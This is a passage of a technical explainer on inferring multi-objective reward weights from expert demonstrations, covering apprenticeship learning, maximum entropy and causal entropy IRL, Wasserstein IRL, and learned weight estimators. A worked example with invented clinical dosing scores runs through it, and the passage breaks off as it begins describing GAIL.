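# Recovering multi-objective reward functions from expert demonstrations, and validating the recovered policies

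## Rewards, objectives and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a decision-maker's goals from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, starts from a reward function and computes the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and works back to a reward function that would explain it. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) define it as modelling another agent's preferences from observed behaviour, which avoids having to specify the reward by hand. In the multi-objective version, the reward has several parts, such as survival and drug toxicity, and the task is to infer the relative weight the decision-maker gave each part.

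The agent could be a driver or a reservoir operator. Clinicians are a natural case because hospitals already record large numbers of their decisions and most treatments do some harm as well as good.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (for a patient, the vital signs, laboratory results and current drugs), a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving to each next state after a given action in a given state. The model assumes that the current state and action contain everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, consider this a mild assumption because a designer can always add more of the patient's history to the state. However, the designer can add only history that was recorded.

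A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as it would now.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. In the inverse problem, the analyst has demonstrations and knows or estimates the transition probabilities, but does not know the reward function.

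### One decision with two objectives

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and the clinician can wait, give a moderate dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, or give a high dose. Each option has a score for its benefit to the circulation and a score for its harm, with harm counted as a negative number. The scores are invented for illustration.

An objective is one measured quantity of this kind; much of the literature says "feature". The scores of an option form a vector φ, which is (6, −2) for the moderate dose. The objective weights form a second vector w, and the weighted sum

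r = w·φ = (weight on circulation × circulation score) + (weight on harm × harm score)

turns the two scores into one reward. Any rule that turns several objectives into a single number is a scalarisation, and the weighted sum is the simplest. The table keeps the weight on circulation at 1 and varies the weight on harm.

| Option | Circulation | Harm | Reward, harm weight ¼ | Reward, harm weight 1 | Reward, harm weight 4 |
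|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate dose | 6 | −2 | 5.5 | 4 | −2 |
| High dose | 8 | −6 | 6.5 | 2 | −16 |

The high dose is best when harm weighs less than half as much as benefit, waiting is best when harm weighs more than three times as much, and the moderate dose is best in between. A clinician who picks the moderate dose therefore reveals only that they weigh harm between ½ and 3 times as much as benefit.

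Pareto dominance can rule out some options without any weights. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, gives the standard definition: one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, so improving on it in one objective means doing worse in another. All three options above are Pareto-optimal. Moving from the moderate dose to the high dose gains 2 points of circulation but loses 4 through harm, while waiting instead of giving the moderate dose avoids 2 points of harm but gives up 6 of circulation. The moderate dose would dominate a fourth option scored (5, −3), because it is better on both objectives, so no positive weights could make the fourth option the best choice.

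The same reasoning applies to long sequences of decisions. Weng notes that a weighted sum gives the same result whether one applies the weights at every step, over a whole history or to the final averages. Once the weights are fixed, the multi-objective problem becomes a single-objective one that standard methods can solve.

### Why not write the reward down?

Setting the weights in a multi-objective reward is difficult. A designer can avoid it by rewarding a single outcome. Riachi and colleagues describe work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which the reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Such a reward is simple and hard to misread, but it ignores length of stay and the cost of treatment. To include those, the designer must say how many days in hospital are worth one percentage point of survival. Clinicians act every day as if they had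 an answer, but hardly any of them could state it. Weng doubts that a single number can value the treatment of a life-threatening illness at all.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving to illustrate why a reward function can be hard to specify. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, and Abbeel and Ng say they drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

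In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to tuning reward weights by hand. The engineer tries a few weightings and stops at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best available. The weights also have no simple relation to the outcomes, so doubling the reward for power output in a power plant need not double the output. The procedure also leaves the trade-off to engineers, who are seldom the people entitled to make it. As an example, they cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The later study tried several scalarisations and found better policies than the earlier one, which had got acceptable results with a single hand-made reward.

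Hayes and colleagues would rather compute the range of good compromises and let the decision-maker choose than infer the weights. *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) takes a similar approach to clinical data, with methods meant to serve many decision-makers whose preferences differ and may change over time. This is the main alternative to inference, and it may well be better where a patient can consider the options. Inference has the advantage when there are too many decisions to ask about, or when the question is what clinicians have been doing. It leaves the trade-off to whoever made the recorded decisions instead of the engineer, but that person was usually not the patient.

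### Copying, comparing and inferring

The most direct way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which learns a policy without inferring a reward. It uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, so it doesn't require transition probabilities or a theory of what the expert wanted.

A cloned policy can fail when circumstances change. Suppose the clinician weighs harm and benefit equally and always gives the moderate dose, and then a patient arrives with failing kidneys, for whom either dose does four times the usual harm. If the records contain no such patients, a cloned policy has no relevant examples to learn from and will probably repeat the moderate dose. The reward is 6 − 8 = −2 for the moderate dose, 8 − 24 = −16 for the high dose and 0 for waiting, so the policy computed from it is to wait. Abbeel and Ng, following a long-standing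 presupposition of the field, treat the reward as the most "transferable" definition of a task in this sense. However, how well the reward transfers depends on its weights. A harm weight of 0.6 fits the clinician's usual choice just as well, but with that weight the moderate dose would still have the highest reward for the new patient, at 1.2.

Rewards can also be learned from pairwise comparisons. An analyst shows someone two courses of events, asks which is better, and fits a reward to the answers. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons as kinds of reward learning that differ in their data. The first is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the second is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Comparisons can cover treatments that no clinician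 ever gave. They also don't require the person answering to act well, so they avoid the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning that the expert acts optimally, which Weng regards as a problem. But someone has to answer the questions, whereas the treatment records already exist.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They were interested in both teaching machines skills from examples and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that favours the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

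Abbeel and Ng saw that for teaching a skill one can do without the right reward. Their argument rests on a quantity they call feature expectations, the discounted total of each objective that a policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the average is over the sequences of states and actions that policy π produces. If the reward at every step is w·φ, the weights come out of the sum as a common factor, and the value of the policy is simply w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

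The treatment example shows this in one step. Suppose the clinician has seen ten such patients, and gave eight the moderate dose, gave one the high dose and waited with one. The average scores are 0.8 × (6, −2) + 0.1 × (8, −6) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (5.6, −2.2). The total reward is 3.4 if both weights are 1, and 1.2 if the weight on harm is raised to 2. Any policy with the same average scores earns the same reward as the clinician's, whatever the weights. An analyst can estimate these averages from the records alone, by averaging over the patients.

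A near match is nearly as good. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations μ_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for all weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Take a policy that gives the moderate dose 73% of the time and the high dose 14%, and otherwise waits. It averages (5.5, −2.3), which is about 0.14 away from the clinician's pair. With weights of ½ and ½ the loss is 0.1, inside the bound.

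With three options and two objectives, only one mixture of options produces a given pair of averages, so a policy that matches the clinician's averages must also choose each option as often as the clinician does. In longer problems, a policy can match the expert on both objectives while acting quite differently from day to day. For example, without discounting, giving a moderate dose today and waiting tomorrow produces the same totals as the reverse order.

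To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng begin with an arbitrary one. They look for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and repeat until the margin falls below ε. The designer then picks a policy from the collection, or mixes several so that the averages come out right. They prove that the procedure stops, and that m demonstrations are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

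m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of objectives, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of states does not appear. With two objectives, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 1,750 demonstrations. That is a guarantee for the worst case.

In the experiments, far fewer demonstrations were enough. The test worlds were grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions, a few of which had a reward. The inverse method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A policy that repeated the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed many more, because it had to learn about over 16,000 cells, while the reward had only 64 weights. The comparison somewhat favors the inverse method, because the reward was a weighted sum of the given objectives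 and the method had the exact transition probabilities. The copying policy did not use these probabilities, and no hospital has them.

On a simulated motorway, Abbeel and Ng's method took two minutes of driving in each of five styles and produced policies that visibly drove in the same style. The recovered weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful driver and +0.23 for one who was trying to hit other cars. The careful driver also preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for those lanes were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the values "generally make intuitive sense". Their theory guarantees the policy's performance, and they state that the procedure need not recover the expert's reward.

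### Copying, understanding and improving

What counts as success depends on what the analyst wants. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes seeking the reward for its own sake from seeking only a policy. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) draws a related distinction between an imitator policy and models that specify what optimal behaviour would be. In clinical use, a further aim is to treat patients better than the recorded clinicians did.

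To copy the expert, the learned policy only has to act like the expert, or match the expert's averages, on patients not used in the fitting. The weights can be wrong without causing harm, as long as the patients and treatments stay the same.

Understanding an expert requires knowing how they weigh their objectives, and good agreement with the expert's actions does not establish those weights. Riachi and colleagues discuss an intensive-care study in which policies based on inferred weights and on equal weights agreed with the clinicians about equally often, although the two sets of weights were very different. An analyst who wants to say that clinicians weigh harm twice as heavily as benefit needs evidence against other weightings, such as choices in varied circumstances where those weightings would have led to different actions.

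If the analyst infers the reward by assuming that the expert's policy is optimal, no policy can score higher on that reward than the expert's. Riachi and colleagues similarly object that treating medical records as optimal undermines the search for better treatment. They add that keeping only the patients who did well is a poor fix, because it tends to leave the milder cases. They still think inferred weights may be a useful starting point for designing a reward.

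If the analyst allows that the expert sometimes makes mistakes, there is room to improve on the expert's choices. With both weights at 1, the clinician's record above is worth 3.4 per patient, and giving everyone the moderate dose would be worth 4. If the two departures from that dose were mistakes, the uniform policy is better by 0.6. But the patient with whom the clinician waited may have had failing kidneys that nobody recorded, in which case the uniform policy would have harmed that patient. The ten recorded choices fit both explanations, so the analyst needs information from outside the demonstrations, such as the patients' later outcomes, to tell which is right.

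Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, deliberately use information beyond the demonstrations. Their program learns unstated constraints from demonstrations, learns a separate policy from rewards it observes directly, and then learns when to use each. They argue that the combination can respect the constraints and still collect more reward than any of the demonstrators, who may be good at showing what to avoid but mediocre at the task. They test this on the video game Pac-Man, where the score is displayed on the screen and a bad policy does no harm.

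## Inferring objective weights by maximum entropy

Many policies can match the expert's average scores, and Abbeel and Ng leave the choice among them to the designer. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) adds a rule for choosing one. The rule selects the highest-entropy probability distribution over whole trajectories among those that match the expert's averages. This yields both a policy and a set of objective weights.

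### From matching averages to a formula

A trajectory ξ is any possible sequence of states and actions, recorded or not. Its scores φ(ξ) are the totals it collects on each objective, which Ziebart and colleagues add up without discounting. The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories,

H(P) = −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ),

is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

For instance, a moderate dose today and none tomorrow gives the same totals as the reverse order. A distribution in which the first order is nine times as common as the second could still match the averages, but the averages provide no evidence for that preference. The highest-entropy distribution makes the two orders equally likely.

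To find this distribution, maximise H(P) under two constraints: the average scores must equal the observed averages φ̃, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, a vector w for the scores and a number λ for the total:

−Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ) + w·(Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ) − φ̃) + λ(Σ P(ξ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) is zero:

−log P(ξ) − 1 + w·φ(ξ) + λ = 0

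So log P(ξ) equals w·φ(ξ) plus a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1:

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)) over all trajectories ξ′

Entropy is concave and the constraints are linear, so this solution is a true maximum. The multipliers are the objective weights, and the sum w·φ(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Such a policy is soft-optimal, meaning it takes better actions more often, with probability exponential in their value, instead of always taking the best one.

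The derivation supports using the formula as a cautious forecast. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) gives a further justification for this use, in a more general version, by showing that the highest-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The derivation does not show that w is what the expert cares about. That conclusion also requires the expert to choose as the formula describes, making small mistakes often and large ones exponentially less often. This assumption is a behavioural model that links the expert's reward to the expert's actions, and the recovered weights are only as good as the model.

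### Fitting the weights

An analyst can find w by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log-likelihood of the records and its gradient are

L(w) = w·φ̃ − log Z(w)

∇L(w) = φ̃ − Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ)

The gradient of L is the observed average score on each objective minus the average expected under the current weights. If the expert scores higher on an objective than expected, that objective's weight should rise. At the maximum the two averages are equal, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same weights. When actions have deterministic results, L has a single peak, which gradient ascent will reach.

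The treatment example has only one decision, so each trajectory is a single option. Suppose the clinician weights circulation and harm at 0.5 each. The rewards are then 0 for waiting, 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the moderate dose and 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 for the high dose. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add to 11.11, so the clinician waits with about 9% of patients, gives 67% the moderate dose and 24% the high dose.

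Now suppose the analyst sees only these frequencies. Dividing one probability by another removes Z(w), which leaves two equations:

log(0.67 / 0.09) = 2.01 = 6w₁ − 2w₂

log(0.24 / 0.09) = 0.98 = 8w₁ − 6w₂

The solution is w₁ = 0.50 and w₂ = 0.51, which differs from the true weights only because of rounding.

The same calculation works on the ten patients described earlier, of whom eight received the moderate dose, one the high dose and one nothing. The log-odds are log 8 = 2.08 and log 1 = 0, which give weights of 0.62 for benefit and 0.83 for harm, so harm now counts 1.33 times as much as benefit. The usual choice of the moderate dose had shown only that this ratio lay between ½ and 3. Its exact value depends on the two unusual choices, because the model treats them as mistakes and infers the weights from their relative frequency. If the clinician gave one patient nothing because of failing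 kidneys that nobody recorded, the ratio of 1.33 is wrong.

With a small sample, there may also be no finite weights that fit the data. If none of the ten patients had gone untreated, for example, the log-odds against waiting would be infinite. A clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce such a record about 39% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the observed averages amounts to penalizing large weights, which keeps them finite.

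### The algorithm for longer sequences

Listing every trajectory soon becomes impossible. Three options at each of 20 decisions already give about 3.5 billion sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid the list by working backwards and forwards through the states, as follows when each action has a certain result:

1. Choose starting weights, for example zero for every objective.
2. Set V(s) = 0 for every state after the last step. Then, moving backwards one step at a time, compute Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + V(s′) for each action, where s′ is the next state, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum over actions.
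3. Convert these values into a policy, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
4. Start from the initial states and move forwards, using the policy to compute how often each state occurs at each step.
5. Multiply these frequencies by the action probabilities and the scores, and add up the results to get the expected total for each objective.
6. Add to each weight a small multiple of the observed total minus the expected total. Return to step 2 until the differences are negligible.

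Step 2 is soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a), whereas the soft version replaces this maximum with a smooth function, log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). For rewards of 0, 2 and 1, the maximum is 2 and the soft value is log 11.11 = 2.41. Ziebart and colleagues write the recursion in terms of exp V, which is equivalent, and use a long fixed horizon for problems with no natural end.

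In the treatment example, zero weights make all three options equally likely, with expected scores of (4.67, −2.67). The clinician, whose weights are both 0.5, averages (5.95, −2.80), so the gradient is (1.28, −0.13). The first step raises the weight on circulation and pushes the weight on harm slightly below zero, which would mean that the clinician prefers harm. Once the weight on circulation has grown, the model assigns too much probability to the high dose. Later steps then raise the weight on harm to 0.5, so an analyst who stopped early could get its sign wrong.

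### Actions with uncertain results

Treatments do not have certain results, and the formula needs a change to allow for that. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the probability of each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions. They presented this as an approximation that holds when chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. In the backward recursion, it replaces V(s′) with

log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp V(s′)

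which gives too much credit to lucky outcomes. Suppose a risky drug leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth −4, while a safe drug always leads to a state worth 1. The risky drug is worth 0 on average, but the expression above values it at 3.3. The model then predicts that the clinician will choose it 91% of the time. When real clinicians avoid it, the fitting procedure has to distort the weights to explain why.

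The problem arises because the entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the patient's response, which the clinician does not control. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, extended the approach to environments with chance outcomes, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey put it on a new footing in 2010 with causal entropy. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the choices, each taken given the state at the time. In the form that Bui and colleagues use, the recursion becomes

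Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = η log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/η)

and the policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/η). The future now enters through its ordinary average. With η = 1, the model predicts the risky drug 27% of the time.

The number η controls how random the choices are. As η approaches zero, the policy always takes the best action, and as η grows, the policy approaches a random choice. Multiplying η and all the weights by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so the choices cannot determine both. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with η = 1 predict the same behaviour as weights of 1 and 1 with η = 2. Analysts usually set η to 1. The ratio of the weights then describes the trade-off, and their overall size describes how consistently the expert chooses.

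Bui and colleagues object that a single η models the expert as about equally random in every state. They give the example of taxi drivers, who may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their method learns the reward together with a level of randomness for each state, which is a function of the state's recorded characteristics. They report that it outperformed earlier algorithms on simulated and human demonstrations. The same concern applies to clinicians, who may be more consistent in emergencies than in mild cases. With a single η, careless choices in mild cases would look like evidence about the trade-off.

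### A test on taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the original method on route choice, where actions have nearly certain results. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles, and split the data into about 13,000 trips. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 objectives described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the weights on a fifth of the remainder and predicted routes for the other 7,403. To save time, they compared each recorded route only with other reasonably good routes.

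The most likely route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival inverse method. The model's advantage was clearer in the probabilities it assigned to the recorded routes, which were on average about three times as high as those from the rival that also produced probabilities. These results measure how well the model predicts routes, but they cannot show whether the method recovered the drivers' true weights, because nobody knows those weights.

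The rival model, which Ramachandran and Amir used in their Bayesian method, applies the exponential formula to one action at a time and assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first road. The rival model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a defect because equally good routes should be equally likely.

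But counting routes equally makes the recovered weights depend on what the analyst counts as a separate option. Suppose a hospital records the moderate dose, given to 67% of patients, under two brand names with identical effects and equal use. If the analyst treats the brands as separate actions, each is given to about 33% of patients, and the recovered weights on benefit and harm fall from 0.50 each to 0.29 and 0.22. Harm now seems to count for three quarters as much as benefit, although the clinician's behaviour has not changed. Dividing continuous drug doses into bins creates the same problem, and a larger sample will not remove it.

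### How many demonstrations are enough?

There are two things to estimate, the expert's average scores and the expert's weights, and they need different amounts of data. For the averages, Ziebart and colleagues appeal to a standard argument based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the truth. If each of K objectives has a total between 0 and 1, then

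m ≥ log(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

independent demonstrations are enough for every average to be within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, two objectives require about 220 demonstrations and 22 objectives about 340. The number of objectives enters only through its logarithm, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's formula it also appears as a factor. Part of that difference comes from what each formula controls, since Abbeel and Ng bound the distance between whole vectors of averages and the formula above bounds each average separately.

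The estimated weights can be inaccurate even when the averages are accurate. In large samples, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is roughly the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, divided by the number of demonstrations. For the clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, records of 100 patients give a standard error of about 0.08 for each weight. A 95% interval for the weight on harm would run from about 0.33 to 0.67, and narrowing it to between 0.45 and 0.55 would take about 1,100 patients. The ratio of the weights is easier to estimate because the two weights tend to be overestimated or underestimated together. With 100 patients, the interval for the ratio would run from about 0.8 to 1.2.

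Waiting is the rarest choice, made for only 9% of patients, yet uncertainty about its frequency accounts for about 70% of the variance in the weight on circulation. A clinician who nearly always gave the moderate dose would be easy to predict but would reveal little about the trade-off. More patients of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in the weight slowly, whereas patients for whom the doses had different effects could reduce it much more.

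These figures are based on the assumption that the behavioural model is correct and the objectives are fully recorded. They also leave out the effect of errors in the estimated transition probabilities, which matters in longer treatments.

### Estimating weights by repeated planning

Other methods also start from a list of known objectives but aim directly at the weights. A group at Chiba University developed two of them. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe both and re-implemented them for comparison. The projection method guesses a set of weights, trains an agent on them in a simulator, compares the agent's total scores with the expert's, and tries again until the totals agree. The later method, multiplicative weights apprenticeship learning, uses the size of each discrepancy to correct the weights.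 After each round it multiplies the weight on objective n by

(1 + √(2 log k / N)) raised to the power −(μₙ − μ_E,ₙ)

where k is the number of objectives, N the number of rounds, and μₙ and μ_E,ₙ the agent's and the expert's totals. If the agent collects more of an objective than the expert did, the weight on it falls.

Both methods require a simulator and demonstrations that are close to optimal. The ten-patient record illustrates the second requirement. Its averages are (5.6, −2.2), and with N = 100 the base of the power is 1.12. Starting from weights of 0.7 on circulation and 0.3 on harm, the best option is the high dose, and one correction changes the weights to about 0.54 and 0.46. The moderate dose is now best, but its scores of (6, −2) still do not match the clinician's averages, so the weight on harm keeps rising relative to the weight on circulation. After nearly 60 rounds, the weight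 on harm is three times the weight on circulation, and waiting becomes best. The next correction reduces the ratio to about 1.3, and then it starts rising again. The weights never converge because no single option reproduces the averages of a clinician whose choices vary.

Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning, which Eto proposed in 2022, applies to planning problems such as staff rosters, where a solver can compute the best feasible plan for any weights. Its name comes from a measure of distance between probability distributions. In *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023), the quantity to minimise is

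F(w) = average of [w·(solver's plan) − w·(expert's plan)]

where each plan stands for its vector of scores. F is the average amount by which the solver beats the expert under the current weights. It cannot be negative, and it is zero when all the expert's plans are optimal for those weights. The algorithm repeatedly moves the weights by a small multiple of the expert's average scores minus the solver's, then returns them to the permitted range, for instance positive numbers that add up to 1. This has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient, with the solver's single best plan in place of an average over all plans.

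Kitaoka and Eto prove that F comes as close as desired to its minimum if the steps shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. With constant steps, they can guarantee only a fixed margin of error. They also argue that maximum-entropy fitting converges if the likelihood has a maximum within the permitted weights. The record with no untreated patients shows why they need this condition.

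Their companion paper, *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023), assumes that the expert's plans are exactly optimal for some weights. Under this assumption, if F is below ε, the solver's plan outscores the expert's by less than ε times the number of recorded decisions in every case. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the solver reproduces every recorded plan exactly when its total scores match the expert's.

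Neither paper contains experiments or proves that the method finds the expert's weights. If a clinician always gives the moderate dose, F is zero for any weight on circulation between 0.25 and 0.67, with the remaining weight on harm, so the algorithm may stop anywhere in that range. The method suits an organisation that wants to automate its rosters, but it gives an analyst little basis for inferring what the planner valued.

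### Learning to read weights from behaviour

The dynamic weight-based method of Lu and colleagues does most of its computation before it receives an expert's demonstrations. They train an agent that can act on any weights, run it with many different weights, and record the total scores. They then train a neural network to predict the weights from the total scores. Given a new expert's scores, the network estimates the weights in under a second. The method assumes that the objectives are known, that the reward is a weighted sum of them, and that a simulator is available for training the agent.

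The experiments used three small simulated worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine chooses among ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. In Traffic, an agent collects two items while balancing speed against obeying road rules and avoiding collisions. In Item Gathering, an agent collects coloured items alongside another agent, and its objectives may include the other agent's success. The demonstrations were either optimal or contained one or two unnecessary steps.

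In Deep Sea Treasure, the network's estimate of the weight on treasure fell in the correct range for all ten treasures, with both kinds of demonstration. Lu and colleagues report that the two earlier methods were correct for 80% to 90% of treasures, but the values they print for multiplicative weights on imperfect demonstrations fall in the correct range for only seven of the ten. The ranges vary greatly in width. An expert who goes for the most distant treasure could have any weight from 0.51 to 1, and the network's estimate of 0.75 counts as correct whichever of these weights the expert has.

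That estimate lies almost exactly in the middle of the range, as do those for the two next most distant treasures. A network trained to minimise squared error should produce such estimates, because when many weights lead to the same behaviour, it returns their average in the training data. If the training weights were spread evenly, the network would estimate about 0.46 on circulation and 0.54 on harm for every clinician who always gave the moderate dose, whatever their real weights were.

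Traffic is a harder test because it has five weights to infer. The table shows the results with optimal demonstrations for the scenario in which the agent always takes the safest route.

| Objective | True weight | Lu and colleagues | Projection method | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Collecting items | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Obeying road rules | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
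| Avoiding collisions | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Avoiding walls | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The new method is accurate on the large weights but estimates the weight on road rules at half its true value. The projection method gives no weight to avoiding collisions, even though the agent takes a long detour to avoid them. In Item Gathering, the new method recovered the competitive agent's weights almost exactly, but for the cooperative agent it estimated the weight on red items as 0.07 when the true value was 0.30. For two other scenarios, the true weights in the results table differ from those in the description of the experiment, so the errors are hard to judge.

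A later version, *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024), tests the method on a harder kind of imperfect demonstration. In half the demonstrations, the agent picks at random among its better actions instead of always taking the best. The method still scored 100% in Deep Sea Treasure. Its error was 95% lower than the projection method's in Traffic and 75% lower in Item Gathering. In those two worlds, however, the error is the difference between the total scores that the true and estimated weights produce, so a wrong weight that leads to the same behaviour adds no error. Lu and colleagues chose this measure because a tiny change in weights can switch an agent to a very different policy. The measure is sensible for judging imitation, but it is a weak test of whether the method has correctly inferred the expert's preferences.

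The comparison with the earlier methods also needs some caution. In the 2023 tests, multiplicative weights put 99% of the weight on time for the always-safe agent, but in the 2024 version the same method performs well in that scenario. This suggests that its results depend heavily on the implementation. More importantly, the demonstrators in both versions were simulated agents of the kind that generated the training data. A network trained on such an agent's mistakes may work poorly on a person's mistakes, and Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work.

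### Adapting from a few recorded steps

*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a family of policies, one for each set of weights, on a fixed set of past data without a simulator. To infer a new expert's weights, the method searches for those that make the demonstrated actions likely under the matching policy. It also favours weights that were common in the training data, and weights under which the observed scores and next states agree with the policy's predicted values. The search produces a bell-shaped distribution over weights, and the centre of that distribution, rescaled to add up to 1, is the estimate.

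The width of the distribution is useful when one objective is a safety limit. An analyst who underestimates the weight on harm may recommend a dangerous policy, so Lin and colleagues raise the weight on each safety objective in proportion to the uncertainty of its estimate. If the estimate for harm is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a moderately cautious setting would use 0.58 and a very cautious one 0.68, before rescaling. More demonstrations reduce the standard deviation and therefore the correction.

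Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with two competing objectives and target weights 0.01 apart. Its policies performed as well as policies given the true weights. They plot the inferred weights against the true ones and describe strong consistency, particularly for one of the two learning algorithms. On separate safety tasks, that algorithm stayed close to the unstated limits, while the other performed poorly because the data contained many bad trajectories. Results improved with more demonstrations but remained usable with 16. Each demonstration is a single step (a state, an action, the scores and the next state), so 16 may cover less than one patient's hospital stay.

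So few steps are enough because every step in the training data is labeled with the weights of the policy that produced it. A simulation can supply such labels, but hospital records do not show how each clinician weighed harm against benefit, which is what the analyst set out to find.

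## What adversarial imitation recovers

Adversarial imitation needs only expert demonstrations and an environment in which a learner can practise, whereas methods that infer objective weights need a list of objectives in advance. It trains a policy against a classifier that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and training ends when the classifier does no better than guessing. The resulting policies often copy the expert very well. How much they reveal about the expert's goals depends on the form of the classifier, and the best-known version of the method reveals almost nothing.

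Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They object that earlier methods solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every new guess at the reward, and that these methods produce a reward function, which does not directly specify how to act.

### Training a policy against a classifier

The quantity that GAIL matches is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

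ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

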